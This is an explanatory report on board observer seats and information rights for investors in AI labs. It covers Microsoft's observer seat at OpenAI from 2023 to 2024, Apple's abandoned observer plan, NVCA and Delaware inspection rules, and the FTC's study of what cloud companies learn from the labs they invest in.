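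Withholding the funding paper may only delay when the cloud company learns about the round. The same NVCA model also requires the company to offer new shares to its major investors before selling them to anyone else, and to tell them the number, price and terms. If the cloud company has this right, it will learn the main terms before the sale. Under the loose clause, the observer hears about the round earlier, while the board is still deciding whether to do it, and can argue against letting in another cloud company.

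If the parties added the competitor exclusion to the strict clause, and their definition of a competitor covered AI models, the lab could withhold all five papers and keep the observer out of every meeting, leaving the cloud company with an observer right in name only. A strategic investor should probably care more about that definition than anything else in the clause.

### How common observers are and why investors want them

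The best-known figures come from *Board Observers*, a 2025 article by Packin and Alon-Beck in the University of Illinois Law Review. It cites the NVCA's survey of venture funds' finance chiefs from the last quarter of 2023, in which 82% of the funds used observers, including every fund with more than $500 million under management. Gasaway and Winter add that 21% planned to increase their number of observers.

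The survey counts a fund with one observer among 50 companies the same as a fund with an observer at all 50, so it does not show what share of start-ups have an observer. It also covers venture funds rather than technology companies that invest in their suppliers or rivals. Packin and Alon-Beck (2026) caution in *The Impact Observer* that their surveys used small, self-selected samples and give only a rough indication. Observers seem to be normal in venture capital, but there is no good estimate of how common they are at AI labs.

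Board observers are much rarer at listed companies, which have to publish regular accounts anyway. Choonsik Lee and Maniraj Muthyala of the University of Rhode Island studied listed companies where an activist investor, one that buys a large stake to change how a company is run, obtained an observer. *Are Boardroom Observers White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) summarises their results. Share prices fell, compared with how they would otherwise have moved, when an investor announced the right to appoint an observer. The companies were later less likely to attract a takeover and more likely to leave the stock exchange or go into liquidation, and their return on assets tended to decline.

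Investors might choose observer seats at companies they already expect to do badly. To address this, Lee and Muthyala used the fact that activists based in places with many securities lawsuits have more reason to avoid becoming directors. The share price effect remained. The approach is sensible, but activists in those places may differ in other ways, and Lee and Muthyala accept that they have not proved that observers cause poor profits. The most likely explanation for the share price effect is that shareholders see an observer as a sign that the activist failed to get a director's seat. We can learn little from this about strategic investors, which can gain from information even if they never change a decision.

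Founders' bargaining power is one reason why investors accept observers. Gasaway and Winter note that the lead investor in a funding round may get a director while the others settle for an observer or quarterly updates. In *Do Board Observers Improve Corporate Governance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Packin and Alon-Beck write that an investor might prefer an observer because it gets closer involvement without a director's liability and may find it easier to comply with antitrust, foreign-investment and pension rules. Regulators have become less willing to accept observers as a way round the antitrust and foreign-investment rules.

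Pension rules matter to venture funds that manage retirement savings, but not much to Microsoft or Amazon. Packin and Alon-Beck attribute Microsoft's choice of a non-voting seat at OpenAI to antitrust law. A large supplier may also want an observer seat to find out what the lab is planning.

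## Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI and Apple's dropped plan

Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board for about seven months, from late 2023 until July 2024. It got the role after OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Apple was about to get a similar role in 2024, according to press reports, but never took it up.

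Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million. He accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping it do so. During a three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026, his lawyers questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about private messages that Microsoft had to hand over. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft had done anything wrong.

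The messages are genuine, but GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, cautions that they are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his case. The messages also deal mostly with the crisis of November 2023. Information about the observer seat itself comes mainly from company announcements and anonymous sources.

### Microsoft's position before the crisis

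Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit arm in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to a January 2026 court order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). OpenAI capped investors' returns at that time, and Microsoft's caps on the three investments were $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion. These add up to $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft had invested. The last cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025.

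None of this money bought Microsoft a seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but Microsoft did have a consent right. According to an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 that GeekWire found among the exhibits, OpenAI needed its investors' approval for "Major Decisions", including changes to its structure, distributions to investors, and any merger or dissolution. Investors' votes depended on how much they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block any Major Decision.

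The 2023 agreement also allowed Microsoft to place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI during the first three years, according to Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026) adds that Microsoft would later be entitled to embed one employee for every 10 at OpenAI.

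Microsoft could therefore stop a merger and learn a great deal about OpenAI's technology. But the nonprofit's directors had the power to hire and fire the chief executive, and the memo's reported list of decisions did not include this.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Four directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. They had told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before because they wanted her to take over temporarily. She phoned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. OpenAI announced the dismissal straight afterwards.

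Nadella testified that he knew nothing about it before then. He thought a director should have contacted him because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His expectation may have been reasonable, but no known contract required the board to contact him.

Two days after the board fired Altman, Microsoft's executives were still trying to find out why. Scott sent colleagues "our best understanding" of what had happened in a message dated 19 November, which was published by Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes correspondence from court cases. Nadella said at the trial that he never got a specific explanation beyond the board's public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

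An observer seat would probably not have prevented the surprise. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were both directors themselves. The other four directors acted without telling either of them, and would hardly have told an investor's representative. An observer who had attended meetings for the previous year might have noticed that some directors no longer trusted Altman, but that would have been a much vaguer warning.

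### Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff

Microsoft had no formal power to reverse the dismissal, but it could offer jobs to the people threatening to leave. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday.

On Sunday 19 November, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, and said Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. Hundreds of OpenAI employees said they would leave for Microsoft too.

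Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had put the cost of taking on OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, including matching the pay and shares OpenAI had promised them. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at the trial offering up to $29 billion. Either figure is about twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI at the time of the plan.

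Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors by making the employees' threat to leave much more believable and giving Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She had voted to dismiss him and lost her own seat as a result, so she has some reason to emphasise outside pressure. But Sutskever, who changed sides and voted to reinstate Altman, gave a similar account, according to Piedmont Exedra, saying he feared that the instability after the dismissal would destroy OpenAI.

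Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He said he mainly wanted to stop OpenAI's staff from going to a competitor, and that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing". He may well be right about his motives, but his offer to hire the staff put the same pressure on the board regardless.

Microsoft could make such an offer because it had money, computing power and rights to OpenAI's existing technology. Nadella had said in a podcast interview about the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Musk's lawyer presented this as evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had meant the technology, in which Microsoft would still have had a stake if OpenAI had collapsed.

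Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), looked at the same events in its inquiry into the partnership. It concluded that Microsoft had been an "influential actor, rather than driver" of Altman's return, according to *Open and shut*, a summary of the decision by the law firm Macfarlanes. This seems fair, because OpenAI's employees could have threatened to leave without Microsoft's support, though fewer people would have believed them.

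### What Microsoft's executives said about new directors

On 21 November, while Altman was negotiating his return, he exchanged texts about possible new directors with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The first public version of the texts hid the names of candidates who were not chosen. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported those names from a fuller version that came out during the trial.

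| Candidate | Reaction from Microsoft's executives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Nadella objected; Scott gave a "strong, strong no" | Not appointed |
| Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Not appointed |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "mercurial" and too risky | Joined the new board at once |
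| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Belinda Johnson, former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great" and Nadella liked the message | Not appointed |
| Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox | Nadella suggested her | Not appointed |
| Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, both with ties to Netflix | Smith suggested and praised them | Not appointed |

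Scott suggested at least six other people. He also offered, not very seriously, to quit Microsoft for six months and join the board himself, and Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down.

Nadella testified that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI, GeekWire reported from the trial. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, and a director who had run Google's cloud business might have been quicker to suggest buying some elsewhere.

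Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that a for-profit giant was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". Nadella answered that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Bret Taylor, who became chair, testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one.

Microsoft probably had less influence than GeekWire suggests when it describes the company's role as close to a "shadow veto". Smith's objection did not keep Summers off the board. Microsoft's executives suggested more than ten people, but only Desmond-Hellmann became a director, four months later. Greene and Gordon were not appointed, but there could have been other reasons for that. The outgoing directors, who had the formal power to choose, were not part of the text conversation.

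Microsoft had far more say than its formal rights gave it. When Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, he asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could phone Summers that evening, and Altman gave him the number. A shareholder without a vote on directors would not normally get to interview a proposed director before the appointment.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested as directors had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

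### The seat and Dee Templeton

On 20 November, Nadella called for changes to OpenAI's governance and said "Surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). OpenAI announced the observer seat nine days later. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* includes messages to staff in which Altman and Taylor both wrote that the new board would include Microsoft as a non-voting observer.

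Microsoft had only the right to send an observer to meetings of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had dismissed Sam Altman and could do so again. Some press reports, including Axios' *OpenAI formalizes Sam Altman's return, gives Microsoft non-voting board seat* (2023), called this role a non-voting board seat, but the observer was not a director.

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft wanted the observer role. Axios reported in *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* that Microsoft had pushed for the role, whereas Microsoft later wrote that it had "accepted" it. Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat, which is consistent with wanting an observer instead.

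Neither company publicly named the observer at the time. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (2024) reported on 5 January that Microsoft had chosen Dee Templeton and that she had already begun attending meetings. It cited one anonymous source, and both companies declined to comment. Templeton had worked at Microsoft for more than 25 years and was its vice president for technology and research partnerships and operations. She reported to Scott, and her team managed Microsoft's work with OpenAI.

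Templeton was an obvious choice because she knew OpenAI well and could understand the board's discussions, but she was badly placed to keep the board's information separate from Microsoft's commercial interests. If she heard in a board meeting that OpenAI was unhappy with its computing supply, she could not easily forget it when she next dealt with OpenAI about computing.

According to *Microsoft ditches OpenAI board observer seat amid regulatory scrutiny* (Foo, 2024), the seat gave Microsoft access to board meetings and confidential information but no vote. The other terms have not been published, so it is unclear whether Templeton received every board paper, attended committees, could report back to Nadella, or had to leave when the directors discussed Microsoft. There is no public record of how many meetings she attended or whether she spoke at them.

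Microsoft's observer may well have missed some of what mattered most to the company. The new board's main early task was an independent review of Altman's dismissal, which Taylor and Summers oversaw and the law firm WilmerHale carried out. A careful board would have withheld its lawyers' findings from her to protect legal privilege.

The role also drew regulators' attention. The CMA opened its inquiry on 8 December 2023, nine days after OpenAI announced the seat, but gave Altman's dismissal and return as the reason. By January 2024, US regulators were examining the partnership too.

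### The plan for Apple's Phil Schiller

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would build ChatGPT into the iPhone, iPad and Mac. In early July, Bloomberg reported that the agreement also gave Apple an observer on OpenAI's board. Apple had chosen Phil Schiller, head of its App Store and former marketing chief, according to the version published in the South China Morning Post, *Apple poised to get OpenAI board observer role* (2024).

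Anonymous sources reported the plan, and neither company announced it. Schiller had not attended any meetings. The arrangement was due to start later in the year, and the details could still change, according to the same report. The plan was probably real, since the Apple commentator Gruber (2024) wrote that the Financial Times had confirmed it separately.

Apple had no known investment in OpenAI, and the ChatGPT deal involved no payment by either side. OpenAI would get access to hundreds of millions of potential users, and Apple would get a chatbot, plus possible App Store fees when people paid for ChatGPT on its devices. Observer rights normally depend on owning shares, but Apple would have received its observer seat purely as a distributor.

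The plan would have made board meetings awkward. Microsoft and Apple are old rivals, and Bloomberg expected Microsoft to want Schiller out of the room when the board discussed Microsoft's projects with OpenAI. Schiller could also have heard OpenAI's product plans while Apple was talking to Google and Anthropic, OpenAI's two main competitors, about offering their chatbots on its devices.

*OpenAI's reported decision to let Apple sit in on its board meetings* (Meyer, 2024) described Microsoft's seat as a way to make sure it got no more nasty surprises. Apple had much less at risk. If OpenAI had run into trouble, Apple would have lost a phone feature that it could have replaced with a rival chatbot. Apple may have asked for the role only because Microsoft had it, but neither company has explained the plan.

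### Microsoft's letter of 9 July 2024

Microsoft gave up the seat about a week after the report on Apple. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 July 2024, which several news organisations saw, Microsoft wrote that it had accepted the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, and that the role had given it insight into the board's work "without compromising its independence". It said it no longer thought the role was necessary because it had since seen "significant progress" and was confident in OpenAI's direction. Foo adds that Microsoft also cited OpenAI's new partnerships, innovation and growing customer base.

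Microsoft's withdrawal took effect immediately. Microsoft wrote that it was confirming its decision, which suggests that the two companies had already discussed it. OpenAI thanked Microsoft for its confidence, and a source told Axios that OpenAI no longer planned to have any observers. The Financial Times reported that Apple would not take up its observer role either.

Most journalists linked the decision to competition regulators. In *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, Bass (2024) wrote that pressure from regulators had pushed Microsoft to show that it was keeping OpenAI at arm's length. European regulators had decided that their merger rules did not apply, because Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but they were still asking about exclusivity, and the British and American inquiries were still open. These reports quote no one at either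 company giving regulation as the reason, and Microsoft does not mention it in the published parts of the letter.

Microsoft's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Microsoft took the seat when OpenAI had three directors and an uncertain future, and by July the board was larger and Altman was back on it. But this doesn't explain why Microsoft left so suddenly, or why Apple dropped its plan, since Apple had never observed the old board or the new one.

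Regulation was probably the main reason Microsoft left its observer seat. The seat was one of the few visible signs of Microsoft's influence, and the company could give it up without losing any money or access to technology. With Microsoft gone, Apple would have been the only outside observer despite owning no known shares, which would have been hard to justify to OpenAI's investors.

The prospect of both companies sitting in may also have turned OpenAI against having observers. Meyer (2024), in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*, quoted a reader who had chaired a listed company and doubted that directors could talk candidly with customers in the room. The reader thought it was fine to invite customers to discuss a particular topic, but not to let them watch the whole meeting.

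Giving up the observer seat had some legal benefit. In January 2025, the US antitrust agencies argued in a statement to the court in Musk's case that the law on shared directors can also apply to observers. In the March 2025 decision that ended its inquiry, the CMA noted that Microsoft had given up the seat.

### The stakeholder meetings

In a statement to Bass, OpenAI said it would instead regularly brief its main partners and investors, and named Microsoft, Apple, Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures as examples. It said the meetings were meant "to share progress on our mission and ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security".

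Gruber suspected that the meetings would serve the same purpose as the observer seats and bet that Schiller would represent Apple at them. The meetings could keep partners informed, but they would not fully replace observer seats. An observer hears directors disagree and sees the papers that managers write for the board, while at a stakeholder meeting OpenAI decides what to present and when. If its directors were losing confidence in Altman again, OpenAI would be very unlikely to mention it in a presentation to four outside companies.

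The meetings did help Thrive and Khosla, two other OpenAI investors with no known observers of their own, because OpenAI planned to keep them informed along with Microsoft. OpenAI has not published any terms for the meetings, so it is unclear whether the four companies had a right to attend or OpenAI could stop inviting them. There is also no known public account of what OpenAI told them or how often they met.

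### Microsoft before, during and after the seat

The table compares Microsoft's position in the three periods up to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which changed its rights again.

| | Before the crisis | While it had the seat | July 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on OpenAI's board | None | None | None |
| Access to board meetings | None known | Could attend and see confidential information | None known; OpenAI offered stakeholder meetings |
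| Approval of "Major Decisions" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right to place engineers at OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as is known |
| Total invested | $13 billion | $13 billion | $13.75 billion |

Microsoft's only known gain from the seat was regular access to the board, and it gave that up without any known compensation. A few months later it invested another $750 million in OpenAI's for-profit arm, so it apparently did not think an observer was essential to protecting its money.

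Microsoft could take that view partly because Nadella and Altman talked directly. That winter, Nadella may have learned more about OpenAI's most important product from Altman than an observer would have learned at board meetings. Toner and McCauley, who were then directors, testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, and Altman asked whether he had "any preference on when we do it".

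However, this kind of access depends on a good relationship with the chief executive. It didn't help Microsoft on 17 November 2023, because Altman himself didn't know the board was about to fire him. An observer seat is most valuable when the board and the chief executive disagree. There was no public sign of such a conflict while Templeton attended, so Microsoft never found out whether the seat would have given it earlier warning.

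Microsoft's case can't establish how valuable an observer seat is to other investors. An investor without Microsoft's veto, engineers and technology licence would have fewer ways to find out what a lab was planning, so it might well try harder to keep a seat. Microsoft also had less need to watch the board because it had discussed the members with Altman in advance.

The approval right mattered much more than the observer seat. When OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025, Microsoft had been without the seat for a year. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" but that the change needed Microsoft's approval, according to GeekWire. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on the change going through by the end of the year, so Microsoft could have held up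 both.

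## Information rights in investment terms

Few investors in a start-up can attend its board meetings, as Microsoft did at OpenAI. Most rely on the company's promise to send them its accounts and budget, which is often enough for a venture fund. A cloud company that invests in an AI lab usually learns far more as the lab's supplier and reseller than its shares entitle it to know.

### What a major investor receives

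The NVCA model agreement that contains the observer clause also requires the company to give every "major investor" the following:

- Annual accounts: a balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and statement of stockholders' equity within 180 days of the end of the year. The parties decide whether an accountant must audit them.
- Quarterly accounts: unaudited figures within 45 days of the end of each quarter.
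- Share count: the number of shares of each class, with options and conversion terms, also within 45 days of the end of each quarter.
- Monthly accounts (optional): unaudited figures within 30 days.
- Budget: the annual budget, with month-by-month forecasts, once the board has approved it.
- Inspection: visits to the company during business hours, access to its books, and conversations with its officers, all at the investor's expense.

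The share count lets an investor work out its own percentage but, unlike the full share register, doesn't name the other shareholders.

The budget is probably the most useful document for a strategic investor, since everything else on the list describes the past. If a lab's budget showed spending on computing doubling in September, a rival could guess that a large training run would start then. An optional term also requires the company to compare its results with the budget and explain any important differences.

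Under the inspection right, the company does not have to create new documents for the investor or disclose anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential information. Read literally, the confidentiality exception could exclude most of a lab's unpublished records. Conversations with officers may well be more useful to the investor than access to the books.

### Who qualifies as a major investor

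The parties set the threshold as a number of shares rather than a percentage, so an investor still qualifies after new share sales dilute its stake. An investor can also count shares held by its affiliates. The drafting notes suggest setting the threshold high enough to spare the company burdensome disclosure, but low enough to include investors that really need the information. Investors below the threshold can ask only for the share count, at most once a quarter.

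An investor can lose its status by selling shares. It can also lose its rights if the company and enough of the other investors agree to change the contract. After a small shareholder called KT4 Partners asked the data analysis company Palantir for information under its investors' rights agreement, Palantir and its other investors amended the agreement in 2016, which removed most of KT4's rights.

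Competitors may be denied all of these rights. One optional phrase in the model withholds the accounts and budget from any major investor that is a competitor, and another withholds inspection rights from any that the board reasonably decides is a competitor. If the agreed definition of a competitor covered AI models, both exclusions would apply to Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An investor offering several billion dollars could presumably have them removed.

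Another optional clause bars the company from giving foreign investors "material non-public technical information", because access to it can make an investment subject to US national security review. Foreign investors can still receive the company's accounts.

### The right to inspect books in Delaware

Shareholders also have a right to information that does not depend on a contract. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder, even one without voting rights, inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. The purpose must relate to its interests as a shareholder, such as valuing its shares or investigating mismanagement of which it has some evidence. Collecting ideas for a rival product does not qualify. If the company refuses, the shareholder can sue.

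KT4 turned to Section 220 after losing its contractual rights. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court held that KT4 was entitled to emails about the change to the agreement, because Palantir had handled the change by email and had few formal records of it.

Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025. The statute had not defined "books and records", but it now limits them to a list that includes:

- the charter and bylaws
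- minutes of board and committee meetings, and papers given to the board or its committees
- annual financial statements for the past three years
- questionnaires that directors and officers complete about their independence

A shareholder must describe its purpose and the records it wants "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If the company has no minutes or certain other basic records, a judge can order it to produce an equivalent. Otherwise a shareholder that wants anything beyond the list, such as emails, must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential.

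Shareholders can still request board papers under Section 220, and a rival might value those more than accounts. But the shareholder has to justify each request, and the company can black out unrelated passages and impose confidentiality terms. The process is useful for investigating suspected wrongdoing but much too slow for following a lab's plans.

Private companies often ask investors to give up their right to inspect company records under Section 220. Under the NVCA model, every investor waives it "to the fullest extent permitted by law" until the company lists. That wording suggests the drafters were not sure a court would enforce the whole waiver. While the company is private, an investor on these terms can use only its contractual information rights. Those rights end at the listing, when the statutory right becomes available again.

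Section 220 gave Microsoft no right to information from OpenAI before October 2025, because it covers corporations and Microsoft had invested in a limited liability company. Members of a limited liability company can agree to restrict their own access to information.

### Financial, strategic and technical information

Standard investment terms mainly give investors financial information. Investors mostly get strategic information, such as release dates and future computing needs, and technical information, such as training methods, through their commercial contracts with the lab.

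| | Examples | Standard investment terms | Commercial contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Revenue, costs, cash | Regular accounts and a budget | Sales through the partner's cloud; sometimes the lab's direct sales too |
| Strategic | Release dates, prices, computing needs | Little beyond the budget | Capacity forecasts, launch plans, prices on the partner's cloud |
| Technical | Models, training methods, chip designs | Almost nothing | Access to models, shared engineers, joint work on chips |

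Much of this sharing is unavoidable. A cloud company can't build a data centre for a lab without knowing how much computing power the lab will need, and can't sell the lab's model without knowing the price.

The source of the information also affects what the investor may do with it. Suppose a lab plans to triple its computing use next year. If a cloud company learns this from the budget it receives as a shareholder, the NVCA terms allow it to use the figure only to manage its investment. If the lab gives the same figure to the cloud company's sales team in a capacity forecast, the company can use it to order chips and plan buildings. Once the investment and sales teams both have the figure, outsiders could not easily tell which copy influenced a decision about the cloud company's own AI models.

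### How the FTC studied three partnerships

The best evidence of what cloud companies learn about the AI labs they invest in comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

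The FTC's orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. They required the companies to provide the agreements, including side letters, and information about governance rights, product releases and the subjects of regular meetings. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and the agency's technology staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

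The staff had to protect the companies' trade secrets, so they blacked out many names and figures and usually wrote about "one" cloud company or "at least one" partnership. Readers often can't tell which of Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a particular right. The findings describe the contracts as they stood in 2024, before OpenAI restructured and before Amazon invested in it.

### What the cloud companies could learn

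At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner lab had for its API, the service through which businesses use the lab's models directly. One viewed weekly revenue trends. In at least one case, a contract required the lab to share financial and performance information that one of the five companies described as "very sensitive".

Weekly figures are much better than what a shareholder normally gets. An investor relying on quarterly accounts under the NVCA terms could wait more than four months to learn how sales went in the first week of a quarter.

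The strategic information was mostly about computing. The FTC quoted one cloud company as writing internally that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The company expected this knowledge to make its chips, networks and data centres more competitive.

Cloud companies also learn about demand from the marketplaces where customers choose among many AI models. At least one company tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies' models, and used the comparison to make business decisions. Microsoft offered nearly 1,700 models in 2024, so it could presumably see demand for models from many labs in which it had no stake. A ban on investing in labs would not have removed this advantage.

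The partnerships gave cloud companies more technical access than any normal investment agreement would, including details of advanced models and the methods used to develop and test them. Early plans for one partnership included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning knowledge about the first and largest stage of training a model. At least one cloud company could collect the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

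Employees transferred much of the knowledge. Under at least one partnership, one company's employees were to spend most of their time working inside the other, and one of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology. This resembles Microsoft's right to place engineers at OpenAI, although the staff did not name the partnership.

Some cloud companies hoped to become better competitors. One described its partnership as a bridge until its own model was good enough. A separate document raised the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research.

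The labs also gained from the exchange, getting engineering help when their systems failed and chips that suited their models better. At least one lab sought, or planned to seek, training data from its partner's products. One participant estimated that joint design work had improved the price and performance of the cloud company's chips, which could help both sides.

The study shows that cloud companies had access to valuable secrets and that some planned to use them, but not that any of them built a better rival model as a result. That would depend partly on whether they keep their cloud, investment and AI teams apart. The FTC listed how those teams share information as a question for future work.

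### Consultation, control and exclusivity

The FTC said that cloud companies had obtained "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". The published evidence is strongest for exclusivity rights and weakest for control rights.

At least one partnership let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab's leaders, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that these rights differed in how often the companies used them and how much they could affect a lab's daily work. Even without a veto, a cloud company that learns of a decision early can argue against it or prepare for it.

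In discussing control, the staff named two examples, Microsoft's former observer seat and Reid Hoffman's time on both companies' boards. Both were already public. The blacked-out passages may contain stronger evidence, but the published text does not show any cloud company controlling a lab.

The exclusivity terms were more concrete. OpenAI had publicly agreed to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. More than one partnership restricted what the lab could offer to other cloud companies. At least one effectively barred the lab from launching a new model through its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud, or from offering its direct customers a substantially better model. One cloud company had also sought equal treatment on features, prices, marketing and salespeople's pay.

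A right to launch on the same day also gives a cloud company advance notice of a release, because its engineers need time to install and test the model. If the cloud company is about to release its own model, it could use the notice to change that model's release date or price. US antitrust law limits how competitors may exchange and use such information.

### What Ferguson and Holyoak disputed

All five commissioners voted to release the study, but the two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to its fifth section. The staff discussed in that section how the partnerships might affect access to computing and skilled workers, make it harder for labs to change suppliers, and give cloud companies an information advantage.

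Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation. He argued that a study of five companies, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future or even about the three partnerships. The staff had themselves written that the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days later, advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

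Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns, though she thought the study described the partnerships in more detail than had been available before. She also suggested examining whether contracts between cloud companies and labs restrict free speech in consumer products, which the study had not done.

Neither commissioner disputed the staff's account of the contracts. Ferguson was right that the staff could not predict the effect on other AI companies, because they had collected no evidence from those companies. But his advice to skip the whole section goes too far, because it also quotes internal documents, including the one about "cloning". Those documents are evidence of what the companies that wrote them thought at the time.

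### OpenAI's condition on investors who back rivals

A lab can also try to protect its secrets by restricting what else its investors own. Reuters reported that when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked investors not to back five rivals: Anthropic, xAI, the research start-up Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and the workplace software company Glean.

Altman later gave a narrower account under oath in Musk's lawsuit. He denied that OpenAI had generally barred its investors from backing competitors, but acknowledged that it had told investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have asked investors not to back competitors while making loss of access the only firm consequence of doing so.

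OpenAI has not published a definition of "non-passive". The term would normally cover an investment that came with a board seat, and perhaps one that came with an observer seat. A small shareholding without special rights would normally be passive.

Venture funds used to be more careful about such conflicts. In 2020 Sequoia Capital abandoned its investment of about $21 million in the payments start-up Finix because Finix competed with Stripe, an older Sequoia investment. Sequoia gave up its board seat, information rights and shares, and let Finix keep the money.

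By 2026 investors in AI labs had largely abandoned this custom. Sequoia, Altimeter, Coatue, Fidelity and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, all of which had already invested in OpenAI, joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, agreed to invest in OpenAI the same month. There is no public record of OpenAI cutting off any investor's access to information.

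Labs most likely accepted investors who held shares in rivals because they needed the money. Few investors can contribute billions of dollars, and rejecting all those with a stake in a rival would have made it much harder to raise such sums. Investors also had good reason to invest in several labs when nobody knew which would succeed.

Altman's condition works better for venture funds than for cloud companies. Amazon has no vote or known board seat at Anthropic, so its stake could look passive. But Anthropic has publicly described a "deep collaboration" with Amazon on designing chips, which gives Amazon technical knowledge that a fund with a board seat might never get. A rule based only on investment terms would not account for that knowledge.

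### What a stock market listing ends

Like the observer's right, the NVCA rights to accounts, budgets and inspection end just before a company lists. The company can stop sending information earlier, starting 30 to 60 days before it expects to file its registration statement, if it reasonably concludes that securities rules require it to.

Once a company is listed, Regulation FD, the US rule on fair disclosure, stops it from privately giving important information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless they expressly agree to keep it confidential. Insider trading law may then stop an investor who receives the information from trading, so many investors would rather not receive it.

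A newly listed company generally has to publish annual accounts within 90 days and quarterly accounts within 45, which is at least as fast as the NVCA terms require. Its investors do lose the budget, any monthly accounts and the right to visit and ask questions.

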